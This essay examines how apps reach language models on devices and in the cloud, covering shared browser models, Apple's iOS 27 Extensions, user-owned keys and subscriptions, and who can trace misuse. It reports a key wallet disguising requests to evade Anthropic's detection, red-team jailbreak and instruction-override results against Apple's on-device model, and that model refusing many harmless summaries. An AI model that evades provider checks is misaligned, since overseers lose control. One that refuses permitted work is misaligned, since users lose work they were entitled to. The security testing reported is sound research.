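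How much the differences matter depends on what a website does with the answer. A summary can be worded differently in Edge and still be useful. But a site might ask the model for a search command, as nvader's program would, and run whatever comes back. If the developer tested that feature only with Gemini Nano, it could fail in Edge. Mozilla's objection is therefore strong for features that feed the answer into other code, and weaker for text that a person will read.

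According to the web designer Matthias Ott, quoted in *Lazy and Prompt* (Hoizey, May 2026), Google shipped the API in Chrome 148 despite deep concerns at the W3C group and opposition from Mozilla and WebKit, the Apple-led project behind Safari. WebKit thus opposed offering websites roughly what Apple already offers apps.

### When one model serves every app

Apps that share a model also share its faults. If someone finds wording that gets past the filters on Gemini Nano, it may work on every website that uses Chrome's model. If an update makes the model worse at copying numbers, every app that uses it to summarise medical notes may start getting doses wrong in the same week. When each app chooses its own model, a fault in one model doesn't affect apps that use others.

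But a shared model is much easier to repair, because the platform owner can correct a fault for every app with a single update. If fifty apps each have their own copy of a faulty model, fifty developers have to notice the problem and release a new version, and some will have stopped maintaining their apps. Sharing is therefore safer when a known flaw needs a quick correction, but riskier when the flaw is subtle, because so many apps will have relied on the model before anyone notices.

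Chromium's guidelines also discuss the risk of side channels, which are indirect ways for one program to learn what another is doing. The guidelines note that the browser will necessarily reuse large models for several purposes. For instance, one website might be able to tell from the model's response time that another had just used it.

These risks are tolerable as long as developers can switch to another model. A developer who distrusts Apple's model can pay to use a different one, and websites can still send prompts to a cloud model instead of Chrome's. The danger Mozilla describes comes later, when so many developers have written for one free model that other browsers have to imitate it.

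### Three ways to route a request

A routing layer is the software that decides which model receives a request. The essay does not settle who should control it. In one passage the operating system picks the best model, and in another the developer does.

When the app chooses the model, as with AnyLanguageModel and Mozilla's proposed extension, the developer can test the prompt on the model that will receive it. A developer who needs every summary to include the dose can look for a model that does this reliably and stay with it. But the developer may pick a model because it is cheap, and the user has no say in which company receives the notes, except by not using the app.

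The $LLM setting would let users choose the model. They know which companies they trust with their medical notes, and they may already pay for a subscription. But models are less interchangeable than text editors. A program that opens the user's preferred editor only needs a text file back, which every editor can produce. nvader would have to write a prompt that worked with dozens of models, including some too weak for the task, and users would blame the program when a weak model got the search command wrong. User choice works better for questions that users write themselves, because they can read the answer and try another model if it is poor.

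If the platform owner chooses the model, developers and users don't have to do anything. The operating system can also check how much memory and battery the phone has left, so it can keep easy requests on the device and send hard ones to a server. But the platform owner has its own model to promote, and neither the developer nor the user can easily tell whether another model would have done better.

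| Who chooses | Example | Who can test the prompt on the model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| App developer | AnyLanguageModel | The developer, before release | The user can't choose which company receives the text |
| User | The suggested $LLM setting | Nobody can cover every model a user might pick | The developer can't rely on the form of the answer |
| Platform owner | Gemini Nano in Chrome | The developer, until the next update | Neither the developer nor the user can pick a better model |

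For a feature like "Summarise", the developer is best placed to choose the model, provided the user can see where the notes are going. A developer could also offer a short list of tested models for the user to pick from. That would give up the simplicity of the $LLM idea but avoid most of the failures.

### Apple's Extensions for iOS 27

In May 2026, Apple seemed ready to give users much more say in which model answers. On 5 May, Bloomberg's *Apple to Let Users Choose Rival AI Models Across iOS 27 Features* (2026) reported, citing people who knew of the plans, that users could choose among several outside AI services for tasks such as writing text and editing images. Apple was working on something similar for Siri.

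MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* reports that a provider would add support for a feature called Extensions to its app, and users who had installed the app could make that provider the default for Writing Tools or for Image Playground, which creates pictures. Siri would answer in one voice and outside services in another, so that users could tell them apart. The default was the most important change because it would handle every request of that kind until the user changed it, whereas under the existing ChatGPT arrangement users approved requests to one outside service.

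Apple didn't mention Extensions when it presented iOS 27 on 8 June. Two days later, Pritchard (2026) asked in *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* what had happened to them. According to The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri*, the first beta included the code, a settings panel and a dedicated section of the App Store, but Apple had switched the feature off from its own servers.

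The Next Web infers three possible explanations. Apple was telling EU regulators that same week that outside access to its new assistant was dangerous, so it was an awkward time to invite other models in. OpenAI was considering legal action over the ChatGPT agreement, which Extensions would have made less valuable. Apple also wanted attention for Siri AI, its rebuilt assistant, which uses a version of Google's Gemini.

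Later in June, Mendes (2026), in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*, reported that the new Siri app available to testers started with Siri and let them switch quickly to ChatGPT. On 14 September, the day iOS 27 came out, MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) reported that someone known as pdfu had found a mechanism called Model Delegation in private frameworks, the parts of the system that Apple reserves for itself. The mechanism would let Claude appear in Siri just as ChatGPT does. AppleInsider's *Siri AI is built to be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT* (2026) went further and described Siri AI as already set up for users to replace. The code is good evidence that Apple prepared for other models, but it doesn't give users a choice until Apple turns it on.

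Siri users have limited control over which model answers. According to OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*, a person with Siri AI can turn on ChatGPT under "Extensions" in the Siri settings. After that, they have to ask Siri explicitly to use ChatGPT before sending it a prompt, photo or file, and they can't turn off the request for confirmation. The instructions include no way to make ChatGPT the default.

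In one respect this is a step back. Under iOS 26, Siri could offer to pass a question to ChatGPT even if the user hadn't mentioned it, and users could turn off the confirmation. People who run iOS 27 without Siri AI can still turn off the confirmation. The Next Web reports that before iOS 27 came out, OpenAI complained that users had to ask for ChatGPT by name, a complaint that fits the new Siri better than the old one.

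The Extensions menu doesn't affect the note-taking app's "Summarise" button, because the developer set that button's model in the code. But if the app supports Writing Tools, a user who has set up ChatGPT may be able to use it to rewrite text on the same page. The app can therefore use one model the developer chose and another the user chose, each with different privacy terms.

### What stays with Siri

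Siri AI keeps the functions that depend most on personal information. Apple (2026) gives the examples of finding a restaurant a friend recommended in a message and a hotel confirmation number in an old email. PhoneArena adds that Siri AI can read what is on the screen and carry out tasks in more than 300,000 apps. ChatGPT receives the user's request, any attachments the user shares and a few technical details. It can summarise a letter the user shares, but the extension doesn't let it search the mailbox for the letter.

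The camera follows the same pattern. On iPhones without Siri AI, users can ask ChatGPT about an object by pointing the camera at it. For iPhones with Siri AI, OpenAI's instructions refer users to Apple's guide to the new Siri mode in the Camera app.

*Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026) reported on 3 November that any developer could now start testing custom actions for Siri AI in their apps, and that Apple would accept apps with these actions in the spring. The note-taking app could then let Siri AI find or file a note. This gives developers a new way to work with Apple's assistant, but it doesn't let users replace it with another.

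Apple says it keeps these functions to itself for security. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), the company says it left Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the EU because of how the European Commission reads the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large platforms. Apple says that reading would force it to give any assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps, and warns that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos. It offered to build an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, that would let other assistants use the same functions safely, and to introduce it over 18 months. Apple says the Commission rejected this and all its other proposals.

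The danger is real, and Chromium's guidelines are based on the same concern. A malicious email could also reach Siri AI, which reads the same messages and emails. The argument therefore supports strict limits on any assistant with this much access, including Apple's own. To justify giving only Siri AI this access, Apple would also have to show that its assistant resists such attacks better than others do, or that it can't hold other companies to the same limits. The Trusted System Agent suggests that Apple believes it can hold them to those limits.

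## How does an app use a key or subscription that belongs to the user?

People who don't want the platform owner's model can pay for another one, either with an API key or through a subscription they already have. If an app uses a key, some of the companies that handle the key on its way to the provider can also read the user's text. The provider may not let the app use a subscription at all, and in 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disagreed about when to allow this.

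### Four ways to handle a key

#### Sent straight from the device

The simplest app keeps the key on the user's device, attaches it to each request and sends the request straight to the provider. The developer has no server in between, so it receives neither the key nor the medical notes. But the app has to read the key to send it, so a dishonest developer could design the app to send the key to the developer as well, and most users would never notice.

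Users can connect Visual Studio, Microsoft's program for writing software, to OpenAI or Anthropic with their own key, or to a model on their own machine. Sethuraman (2026) announced this on 11 November in *Bring Your Own Model is now generally available in Visual Studio*. Users don't have to sign in to GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing code. The feature works on a network with no internet connection if the model is on that network, so requests don't have to pass through Microsoft's servers.

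Users can keep several connections to the same provider, for example one called "Work" and one called "Personal", each with its own key. Administrators can turn the feature off for their organisation. They can also run a gateway and give employees its address to enter in place of OpenAI's. Visual Studio would then send prompts straight to the gateway, where the employer could read them.

#### Passed through the developer's server

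In TanStack's design, the key stays in the user's browser between requests. If the browser supports passkeys, which people unlock with a fingerprint, face or PIN, TanStack's code uses one to save the key. Otherwise the key stays in memory only until the tab closes, and the user has to paste it again next time.

When the user presses "Summarise", the browser sends the notes to the developer's relay, along with only the key for the provider that will answer. It puts the key in the request's header, apart from the notes. Developers often keep a copy of the message text, so this makes them less likely to save the key by accident.

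During the call, the relay can read both the key and the notes. Users can't check whether it keeps the key afterwards, because the developer runs it. Even an honest developer can expose the key by mistake, so TanStack warns developers never to log the raw key and supplies a function that hides most of it in error messages.

The relay can also hold the developer's own key and use it for people who haven't supplied one. Two people could then press the same button and use different accounts. One would pay for their summary under their own contract with the provider, while the developer would pay for the other person's summary and be accountable for it.

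Raycast's *Bring Your Own Keys* explains that people without the company's paid Pro plan can use Raycast's AI features with their own key, but only with models Raycast already offers. A small key icon marks the models that will run on the user's account, which helps users watch their costs. The requests still pass through Raycast's servers, and Raycast has to be able to read the prompts to edit them there.

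#### Stored in a gateway

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, sells a gateway for AI requests. Without stored keys, an app has to send the provider's key to the gateway with every request. Cloudflare's *BYOK (Store Keys)* explains how a customer can instead save the key with Cloudflare once. The app then sends only a token that admits it to the gateway, which attaches the stored key and forwards the request.

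Someone who steals the token can still run up charges through the gateway, but doesn't get the provider's key. The customer can replace that key without changing the app, see when the app last used it, or delete it. The gateway can also limit spending and the number of requests, whatever the app does.

Cloudflare uses the label "bring your own keys" for keys used through its gateway, but "your" refers to the Cloudflare customer, who is usually an app developer or an employer. Someone using the app, such as a person typing up medical notes, may have no key and not know the gateway exists, so the label alone doesn't show users whose account the app is using.

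Kilo runs a gateway that individual users can connect to their own accounts. It encrypts and stores the credentials for a connected ChatGPT subscription, and code the user is working on passes through the gateway with each request. Encryption protects the stored credentials from someone who steals the database, but Kilo must be able to decrypt them to use them. A gateway is also attractive to thieves because it holds many customers' credentials in one place.

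#### Held in a wallet

Byoky is a free, open-source wallet for API keys that runs as a browser extension or a phone app. Pogorelec (2026), in *Byoky*, compares it to MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet. An app requests access, the user approves, and the app receives a temporary session token. To get a summary, for example, the app sends a request to the wallet, which attaches the key and forwards the request to the provider. The app never receives the key, and the user can revoke the app's access with one click.

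The wallet encrypts the keys on the user's device with a master password of at least 12 characters. It runs a calculation 600,000 times to turn the password into an encryption key. The owner barely notices the delay, but a thief who has copied the encrypted file has to repeat all 600,000 runs for every guess.

Users can cap what each app spends. The wallet also logs on the device which app made each request, which provider received it and whether it succeeded. Someone with keys in five apps would otherwise have to work this out from the providers' bills.

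Byoky can also translate between providers' formats, so a user could run an app written for Claude on an OpenAI key without the developer's help. But the wallet translates only the format, so Mozilla's objection about prompts tuned to one model applies here too.

The project says it needs no servers. Pogorelec writes in the article's summary that this claim "needs a closer look", but the article doesn't explain why. The claim is plausible for the basic case, because a wallet in a browser can send requests directly to a provider. Users would still need to know whether any other feature relies on a server that Byoky runs, and whether keys or prompts pass through it. The code is public, so someone with the skill can check.

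Even if the claim is entirely true, the wallet protects the key but not the notes, which the app already has and can still upload.

The table compares the four designs. It leaves out the provider, which receives the key and the prompts in every design, and the app on the user's device, which always has the prompts.

| Design | Example | Who else can read the key | Who else can read the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
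| Sent straight from the device | Visual Studio | The app | Nobody, unless the address belongs to a gateway |
| Passed through the developer's server | TanStack, Raycast | The app; the developer's server | The developer's server |
| Stored in a gateway | Cloudflare, Kilo | The gateway's operator | The gateway's operator |
| Held in a wallet | Byoky | The wallet | The wallet, on the user's device |

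The wallet is the best of these for someone worried mostly about an unexpected bill, because it hides the key from apps and limits what each can spend. A direct connection protects the medical notes just as well, and their privacy depends mainly on whether the app's developer can be trusted with them.

### How subscription sign-in works

All four designs assume that the user has an API key, but most people don't. They are much more likely to have a ChatGPT or Claude subscription.

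A user who connects a ChatGPT subscription to Kilo lets Kilo use the plan's allowance and renew its own access, so the user doesn't have to sign in each time. Kilo then marks the models that the subscription covers, which don't include every OpenAI model. Apps can send requests through the subscription in only one of OpenAI's two main formats, so some developers would have to rewrite part of their app.

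According to Kilo, the limit that users can set for each app starts at 100 percent of the allowance. If someone connects three apps and doesn't change the settings, any one of them can use the whole allowance. Connecting the same subscription in several places doesn't increase the allowance.

An app can use up the allowance quickly if it runs an expensive model. In OpenAI's own Word, Excel and PowerPoint features, for example, GPT-6 Astra costs 50 times as many credits per input token as GPT-5.6 Luna. Users can also buy extra credits and share them with partner apps, but OpenAI has a separate control for this, so an app with access to the monthly allowance doesn't automatically get the extra credits.

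Kilo doesn't switch to a paid route when the allowance runs out, but it may if it fails to renew its access to the subscription. It then sends the request with a saved API key or charges it to Kilo credits, so a user who thinks the connection is free could get a bill.

At a company, an owner or administrator can connect a ChatGPT account to Kilo's shared services, such as automatic code reviews. Colleagues who trigger those reviews then use that one person's allowance. OpenAI sees that person's account, much as it sees the developer's account when an app runs on the developer's key.

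### Why a flat fee fits badly with agents

A provider can charge a fixed monthly price because most subscribers use far less than their plan allows. An agent can use much more than a person because it can work around the clock. OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs agents continuously, became popular partly because people could connect it to a Claude subscription. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported that some agents ran all day and night on plans that cost $20 a month.

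In *Tell HN*, a Hacker News thread started by firloop, a commenter called jmalicki guessed that a typical subscriber uses about 15 percent of the plan's theoretical maximum. If so, an agent that used all of it would cost the provider between six and seven times as much. If a $20 plan allowed at most $100 worth of computing a month, a typical subscriber would cost the provider $15, leaving $5. The agent would cost $100, so the provider would lose $80 and need sixteen typical subscribers to make up for it.

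Those figures are only an illustration. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic restores third-party agent access with new usage limits* (2026) reports a more dramatic example, in which people on plans of $20 to $200 a month ran agents that used hundreds or thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

Another commenter, goosejuice, didn't accept this as a reason to exclude outside tools. Claude's plans already limit use over five hours and over a week, so Anthropic could lower those limits if they were too generous. To get as much as possible out of a plan, goosejuice regularly used Claude Code's own /loop command, which repeats a task automatically. The commenter thought Anthropic was subsidising its own tools to keep people on its platform.

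Lower limits would also stop people who work intensively for an afternoon and then not at all for two days. A third commenter suggested counting round-the-clock use more heavily than short bursts, which would have slowed down agents without any check on which program they ran in.

Anthropic has one technical reason to treat tools differently. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* explains that Anthropic designed Claude Code to make heavy use of prompt caching. An agent repeatedly sends the model much the same text, and caching lets the provider reuse work it has already done on that text. If an outside tool arranges its requests badly, the same task costs Anthropic more.

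But tools can fix poor caching. When Anthropic cut OpenClaw off from Claude subscriptions, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, contributed changes that improved OpenClaw's caching, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers*. The cost of agents is a good reason to keep them off flat-rate plans, but it doesn't fully explain why Anthropic excluded other people's tools but still allowed automated use of its own.

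### Anthropic and Google act against OpenClaw

Anthropic's written rule reserves subscription logins for Claude Code and Anthropic's other apps. Other developers may not offer a Claude login, collect or store a user's login, or act as a go-between for it. They are supposed to use API keys instead. Anthropic also says that its advertised usage limits assume "ordinary, individual usage" and that it may enforce its restrictions without warning.

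Anthropic gave little warning in April. Cherny announced late on Friday 3 April that Claude subscriptions would stop covering OpenClaw at noon the next day, California time. Anthropic told subscribers in an email, which firloop posted, that the policy applied to all "third-party harnesses" (outside programs that run a model as an agent) and that other tools would follow shortly.

Subscribers could still connect OpenClaw to their Claude account, but had to pay for its usage in addition to their monthly plan. To soften the change, Anthropic offered them a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, discounts of up to 30 percent on prepaid usage, and a refund if they wanted to leave. Cherny attributed the change to limited capacity, writing that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools".

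Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, said that he and the investor Dave Morin tried to talk Anthropic out of the change but only got it delayed by a week. He accused Anthropic of copying popular features from OpenClaw into its own closed product and then shutting out the open-source version. Steinberger worked for OpenAI by then, so he was not a neutral witness. But the order of events doesn't settle the dispute in Anthropic's favour either. A company can be short of capacity and also prefer to give what it has to users of its own products, and Anthropic said as much in its email.

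Google had faced a similar dispute by April. Some people had connected OpenClaw to their Google subscription with the login for Antigravity, Google's tool for programming with agents. Google's terms forbid using Antigravity with other companies' products, and mention OpenClaw by name. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on Google's forum for AI developers, subscribers complained that Google had locked them out of Antigravity and that their appeals went unanswered.

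Not all of them had meant to break the rule. One said that OpenClaw had switched to the Antigravity login by itself and they noticed only afterwards. Another blamed their ban on an extension that only tracked how much of the allowance was left.

One participant defended outside tools by pointing to Gemini CLI, a Google program that people use by typing commands. Google publishes its source code, including the details the program uses to identify itself when a user signs in. The participant compared using that login in OpenClaw to reading Gmail in another company's email program. The comparison is fair technically, but Google chooses to let other email programs connect to Gmail, and it had chosen not to let outside tools connect to Antigravity.

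Google then announced in the thread that it was automatically lifting the bans on all affected accounts. When someone asked whether they could now use a Gemini subscription with OpenClaw, the reply quoted the same prohibition, which still applied.

### Anthropic's second plan, and its pause

In May, Anthropic announced a different approach, under which each subscriber would have two budgets from 15 June, according to The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use*. The ordinary plan limits would cover a person's work in Claude's chat, Claude Code or Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office tasks). A separate monthly credit of $20 to $200, depending on the plan, would cover use by programs. Anthropic would charge that use at normal API rates, and unused credit would expire at the end of each month.

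News outlets reported this as the return of OpenClaw to Claude subscriptions. That was partly true, but $20 of credit at API rates covers much less use than a $20 subscription does. Subscribers who used up the credit couldn't use their ordinary plan limits instead and would have had to buy more.

The plan answered goosejuice's objection. The second budget would also have covered Claude Code when another program runs it through the "claude -p" command, and agents that developers build with Anthropic's own Agent SDK (a software kit). Anthropic would have distinguished use by people from use by programs, regardless of who made the tool. This distinction fits the argument about cost much better than the April rule did.

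Anthropic paused the change on 15 June, the day it was due to take effect. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* says that the Agent SDK, "claude -p" and third-party apps "still draw from your subscription limits".

This is hard to reconcile with a warning that at least one tool showed its users. In July, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), a programmer's blog post, reproduced the warning from Pi, an open-source coding agent that lets users sign in with a Claude account. The warning said that Anthropic charges by the token for third-party use, outside the plan.

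The difference may come from how each tool connects to Claude. Pi signs in to the user's Claude account directly. According to OpenClaw's documentation, it can instead run Claude Code through "claude -p", in which case Anthropic receives requests from its own program. However, Anthropic's June statement mentions third-party apps without making this distinction, so a subscriber who wants to avoid a surprise should run a short test and then check the usage page in their account.

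Anthropic's sales pages seem to conflict with its written rule, which doesn't permit other developers to offer a Claude login. *Buy usage bundles* offers prepaid use, such as $1,000 worth for $700, and says the balance works in "third-party products that use your Claude account". Anthropic may have separate agreements with some products, which would explain the difference, but an ordinary developer can't tell from these pages which ones.

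In October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans, which subscribers spend with an API key. Anthropic knows in advance the most each subscriber's credits can cost it, so it has less reason to care which program uses them.

### OpenAI lets outside tools in

OpenAI, by contrast, allowed subscribers to use their ChatGPT plan in the agent of the code editor Zed. Zed's maker announced this on 15 May, two days after the reports about Anthropic's two budgets began to appear. Zed (2026) said subscribers would get the same amount of use as in Codex, OpenAI's own programming agent, which comes with every ChatGPT subscription. Zed's maker presented this as a welcome exception, since GitHub was also about to charge for its Copilot assistant by use.

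OpenAI's generosity to outside tools is natural while a competitor is restricting them. The Decoder doubted that OpenAI could keep its prices if it faced the same surge in demand. Most OpenClaw users had probably been running Claude, so OpenAI hadn't yet seen demand on that scale.

OpenAI then built a formal system for outside apps, starting with login. Firerun's *Supabase Now Lets You Sign In With ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Supabase, a database service, added a ChatGPT login on 29 July, and that OpenAI officially launched the feature on 2 August with six partners. OpenAI lists them as Airtable, GitLab, HubSpot, Notion, Supabase and Vercel. At this stage, the login worked like a "Sign in with Google" button. It saved people from creating another password but didn't pay for anything.

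The payment part, which lets apps ask to draw on a user's plan, followed on 29 September at OpenAI's developer conference. According to Kilo, it works with the Go, Plus and Pro plans, in apps from OpenAI's commercial launch partners and in open-source apps such as Kilo. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go* describes it as "subject to plan limits and partner eligibility". Other developers can register their interest through a form.

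By December 2026 the three companies' positions were as follows.

| Company | Can an outside tool use the subscription? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partly | Developers may not offer a Claude login; users may run unmodified Claude Code, and other programs can run it for them; some tools that sign in directly cost extra |
| Google | Not with Antigravity | The terms forbid outside tools; Google lifted its bans in the spring without changing the rule |
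| OpenAI | Yes, in a limited preview | The app must be a partner's or open source; the user must approve it and can set a limit |

The entry for Google is the least certain, because its last clear statement dates from the spring.

### Who picks the apps?

A user with an API key chooses which apps can use it. The developer of the note-taking app can add a box for a key without applying to the provider, and anyone with an OpenAI or Anthropic account can paste one in, although the provider's terms may restrict what users do with their keys. The provider may not know which app a request came from, especially if the request passes through a relay or gateway.

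With subscription sign-in, the provider decides which apps may request access. OpenAI records which app the user signed in to, which permissions the app requested and whether the user agreed. These records should let OpenAI block a misbehaving app for all users without cancelling anyone's subscription. A company's administrators can also decide which apps their employees may connect.

Approving an app through OpenAI, rather than pasting in a key, gives users some protection. If a user pastes a key into a malicious app, the key works anywhere until they revoke it. An app approved through OpenAI instead gets a share of the user's allowance, which they can cap or withdraw in their ChatGPT settings. OpenAI has also had a chance to review the app first, although its public instructions don't specify what it checks.

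OpenAI and Anthropic also sell coding agents, so they compete with some of the apps that want to use their subscriptions. OpenAI could turn down an app because it is dangerous or because it competes with Codex, and outsiders couldn't tell which was the reason. Admitting open-source apps reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since many small developers want to sell their apps.

The provider's control is also imperfect. Anthropic tries to detect whether requests on a Claude subscription come from its own software, but Pogorelec found that Byoky disguises requests from outside agents to get past that check. Users with an API key don't need such a workaround. Those who rely on one risk their accounts and may lose access whenever Anthropic improves its detection.

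Some subscriptions come with API credits, which subscribers can spend in apps that can't use the subscription itself. Anthropic includes them in its Max, Ultra and Team plans, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help pages list a similar benefit for eligible subscriptions. A Claude Max subscriber can't use the plan in the note-taking app, but can create an API key, paste it into the app and pay for the summaries with the credits.

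## Who can see, stop and trace misuse?

When users pay for the model themselves, the app's developer is no longer part of the contract and may never receive the text. That removes one party that might have noticed misuse. If a fraudster uses the "Summarise" button to write letters to pensioners, as in the earlier example, someone has to notice the letters before anyone can block more of them or trace the sender. Who can do this depends on where the model runs and whose account pays for it.

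### Five points of control

The app always has the text, but its developer can read it only if the app sends it to the developer's server. Even without a server, the developer can build a check into the app, such as a limit of twenty letters a day. If the app has user accounts, the developer can also close the fraudster's account.

The platform runtime handles the text only when the operating system's own model answers. On Android, Google runs safety checks on both the prompt and the answer inside AICore.

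A gateway's operator can read requests from many apps and customers, so it may notice a pattern that no single developer could. It can also limit a customer's spending or block the customer, but many requests never pass through a gateway.

The model provider receives every request to its cloud model, and can refuse it or suspend the account behind it.

The payment account reveals much less, because a card company sees amounts and dates but not the letters. At a hundredth of a cent each, a thousand fraudulent letters would cost only ten cents. But a thief using a stolen key may run up a large charge, so a bill is more useful for spotting stolen keys. It can also help investigators find the name of someone who paid with their own card.

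| Point of control | Model on the device | Developer's key | User's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | Developer can build in checks, but learns nothing unless the app reports back | Developer can build in checks, and can read requests that pass through its server | Developer can build in checks, and can read requests that pass through its server |
| Platform runtime | Can refuse a prompt or an answer | No role when an outside cloud model answers | No role when an outside cloud model answers |
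| Gateway | No role | Can read, limit or block requests, if the developer uses one | Can read, limit or block requests, if the app or user has chosen one |
| Model provider | Receives no requests | Can read and refuse requests; suspending the account stops all the app's users | Can read and refuse requests; suspending the account stops one customer |
| Payment account | No charge | Developer's bill, with all users combined | User's bill, with all the apps that use the account combined |

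### Why an on-device model leaves no trail

A cloud provider can log every request because each one has to reach its servers. A phone that already has the weights can run the model without sending anything. The provider of that on-device model also doesn't need to require a key, since it charges nothing per request. It therefore has no record to search or account to suspend.

AICore has no direct internet access. Google says it isolates each request and keeps no record of the prompt or the answer, so Google would have no record of the fraudster's prompts to give the police.

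Apple and Google control both the operating system and the model, so they could have designed the operating system to report suspicious prompts or to turn the model off on a particular phone. They chose to protect users' privacy instead. The maker of an open-weight model doesn't have that choice once people run the model on their own computers.

Private Cloud Compute is an intermediate case. Apple ties each user's daily limit to an iCloud account, so it could act on that account. It could also notice that someone used their full allowance every day, but Apple says it never stores the requests, so it could not look up what they used it for.

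*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026), by two Google employees, compares what Apple, Google and Microsoft have published about such services. They scored each service from 0 to 3 on five measures. Private Cloud Compute and AICore each got a 2 for how they handle stored data, because Apple and Google specify that these services don't keep requests. They couldn't score AICore or the 2025 version of Apple's on-device service on accountability, because the public documents didn't establish a named owner, or a specific promise about complaints or reviewing changes. In an earlier trial of the method, two assessors disagreed on only one of 20 items, which was AICore's accountability. The study covers only public documents, so Apple and Google may have unpublished internal procedures.

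Chung and Badhe also propose a log for organisations that manage many devices. It would record the software version, the type of event and where data went, but not the text. Security staff could notice that an update had started sending data somewhere new. The log wouldn't reveal the fraudster, because the wording is what makes the letters harmful. To catch the fraudster, a log would have to record the text, including everyone else's medical notes.

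An investigation would probably start with a victim. For example, a pensioner reports a fraudulent letter, the police trace the money to a suspect, and they may find drafts of the letter in the note-taking app on the suspect's phone.

### How much do the guardrails stop?

Because no company reads the requests, preventing misuse depends mostly on the guardrails. According to Apple's technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), the framework enforces "a base level of safety", and Apple used human reviewers and automated grading to test both the models and the features that use them.

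*A First Look* (2025) reports tests by the security company CyCraft of a beta version of Apple's on-device model in June 2025. Another AI model judged most of the results. Apple's model scored 99.5 percent on 2,280 known prompts designed to draw out forbidden content, the best of the models tested. It did less well when prompts tried to override a developer's own instructions, blocking 70.4 percent of 196 attempts. Two of the other models blocked 69.5 percent, or about two fewer attempts.

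CyCraft then used an automated attacker that kept adapting its requests. In 13 of 50 runs, Apple's model gave technical detail that CyCraft's reviewers thought an attacker might find useful. This is probably a better guide than the 99.5 percent to how well the guardrails would resist a persistent person, because the 2,280 prompts behind that figure came from public research and didn't change in response to the model. Developers can also help by putting the key words of their safety rules in capital letters. When CyCraft did this, the model blocked 76 percent of 196 attempts to override the rules, about 11 more than it blocked without the capitals.

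Fox News reports that another group, RSAC Research, got past the protections in 76 of 100 tests, told Apple in October 2025, and says Apple strengthened them in iOS 26.4.

The two groups used different attacks, so their figures don't show that the model got worse between June and October. The RSAC case illustrates that, without a log, someone has to find a weakness and tell Apple about it. Apple can then protect every phone that installs the update, but it can't search old requests to find out who had already exploited the weakness, as a cloud provider that keeps logs could.

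### When guardrails block harmless text

Guardrails also block harmless requests. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (August 2026), Pandey, Pandey and Raghu tested Apple's on-device model in the form available to app developers. They asked it to summarize 310 harmless texts, including emails, news and technical discussions. The model refused 57 of them, or 18.4 percent. Three open-weight models of similar size refused none.

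If medical notes were wrongly refused at the same rate, the note-taking app with 50,000 users would fail to produce about 18,400 of its 100,000 daily summaries. This is only an illustration, since the test didn't use medical notes. The operating system version wasn't recorded either, so we can't tell whether Apple's later adjustments have reduced the problem.

Apple offers developers a more permissive setting for apps that transform a user's own text, but in the test it changed the result for only 1 of 304 texts. In *Foundation Models*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer describes a health app that summarises users' own glucose and menstrual cycle data. The app worked on iOS 26, but the model refused every prompt after an update to the second beta of iOS 27. With the permissive setting on, the filter let the prompts through, but the model still refused them. The setting may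 therefore loosen the filter without changing the model's trained tendency to refuse, which could explain the test result.

A second developer in the thread had the same trouble with a journaling app. In another thread, *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer reports that requests that used to work began failing around the release of iOS 26.5. These are individual complaints, two of them about a beta, so they don't show how common the problem is.

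In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, Apple staff ask developers to send in prompts that wrongly trigger the guardrails, so that Apple can find blind spots in its own tests. Apple needs researchers' help with attacks for the same reason.

Wrongful refusals can also make apps less safe. A developer who gets enough complaints may build an open-weight model into the app instead, and Apple's guardrails would then no longer apply to any requests, including the fraudster's. Or the developer may switch to a cloud model. The provider could then read the requests and suspend an account, but everyone's medical notes would leave the phone.

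Pandey and colleagues found that the model can also answer when it shouldn't. They asked it 110 questions based on false assumptions, such as questions about things that don't exist, and it confidently made up answers to 69 percent of them. When asked how confident it was, it nearly always gave a figure close to 99 out of 100, so users couldn't use that figure to tell its wrong answers from its right ones.

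A developer can catch many of these errors by running the same question five times and withholding the answer if the answers differ. In a test on 76 questions with false assumptions, this cut confidently invented answers from 75 percent to under 3 percent. But it takes up to five times as much computing, and the app answered only 28 percent of ordinary factual questions.

### How much does the missing log matter?

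A missing log is less worrying if the model can't do much harm. Apple's standard on-device model is far too small to help with a serious cyberattack. An attacker who wanted to avoid a provider's log could instead download a much stronger open-weight model and run it on their own computer, without Apple's or Google's filters.

Some attackers seem to do this already. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), about a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the post says attacks have become cheaper largely because hacking software is widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

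A phone's model therefore adds little to what a determined attacker can do. It may add more for people who would never install an open-weight model, because Apple's model comes with the phone, and writing a fraudulent letter or an abusive message to a classmate takes little skill. Guardrails are most useful against these users, since people who make one clumsy attempt are less likely to persist after a refusal.

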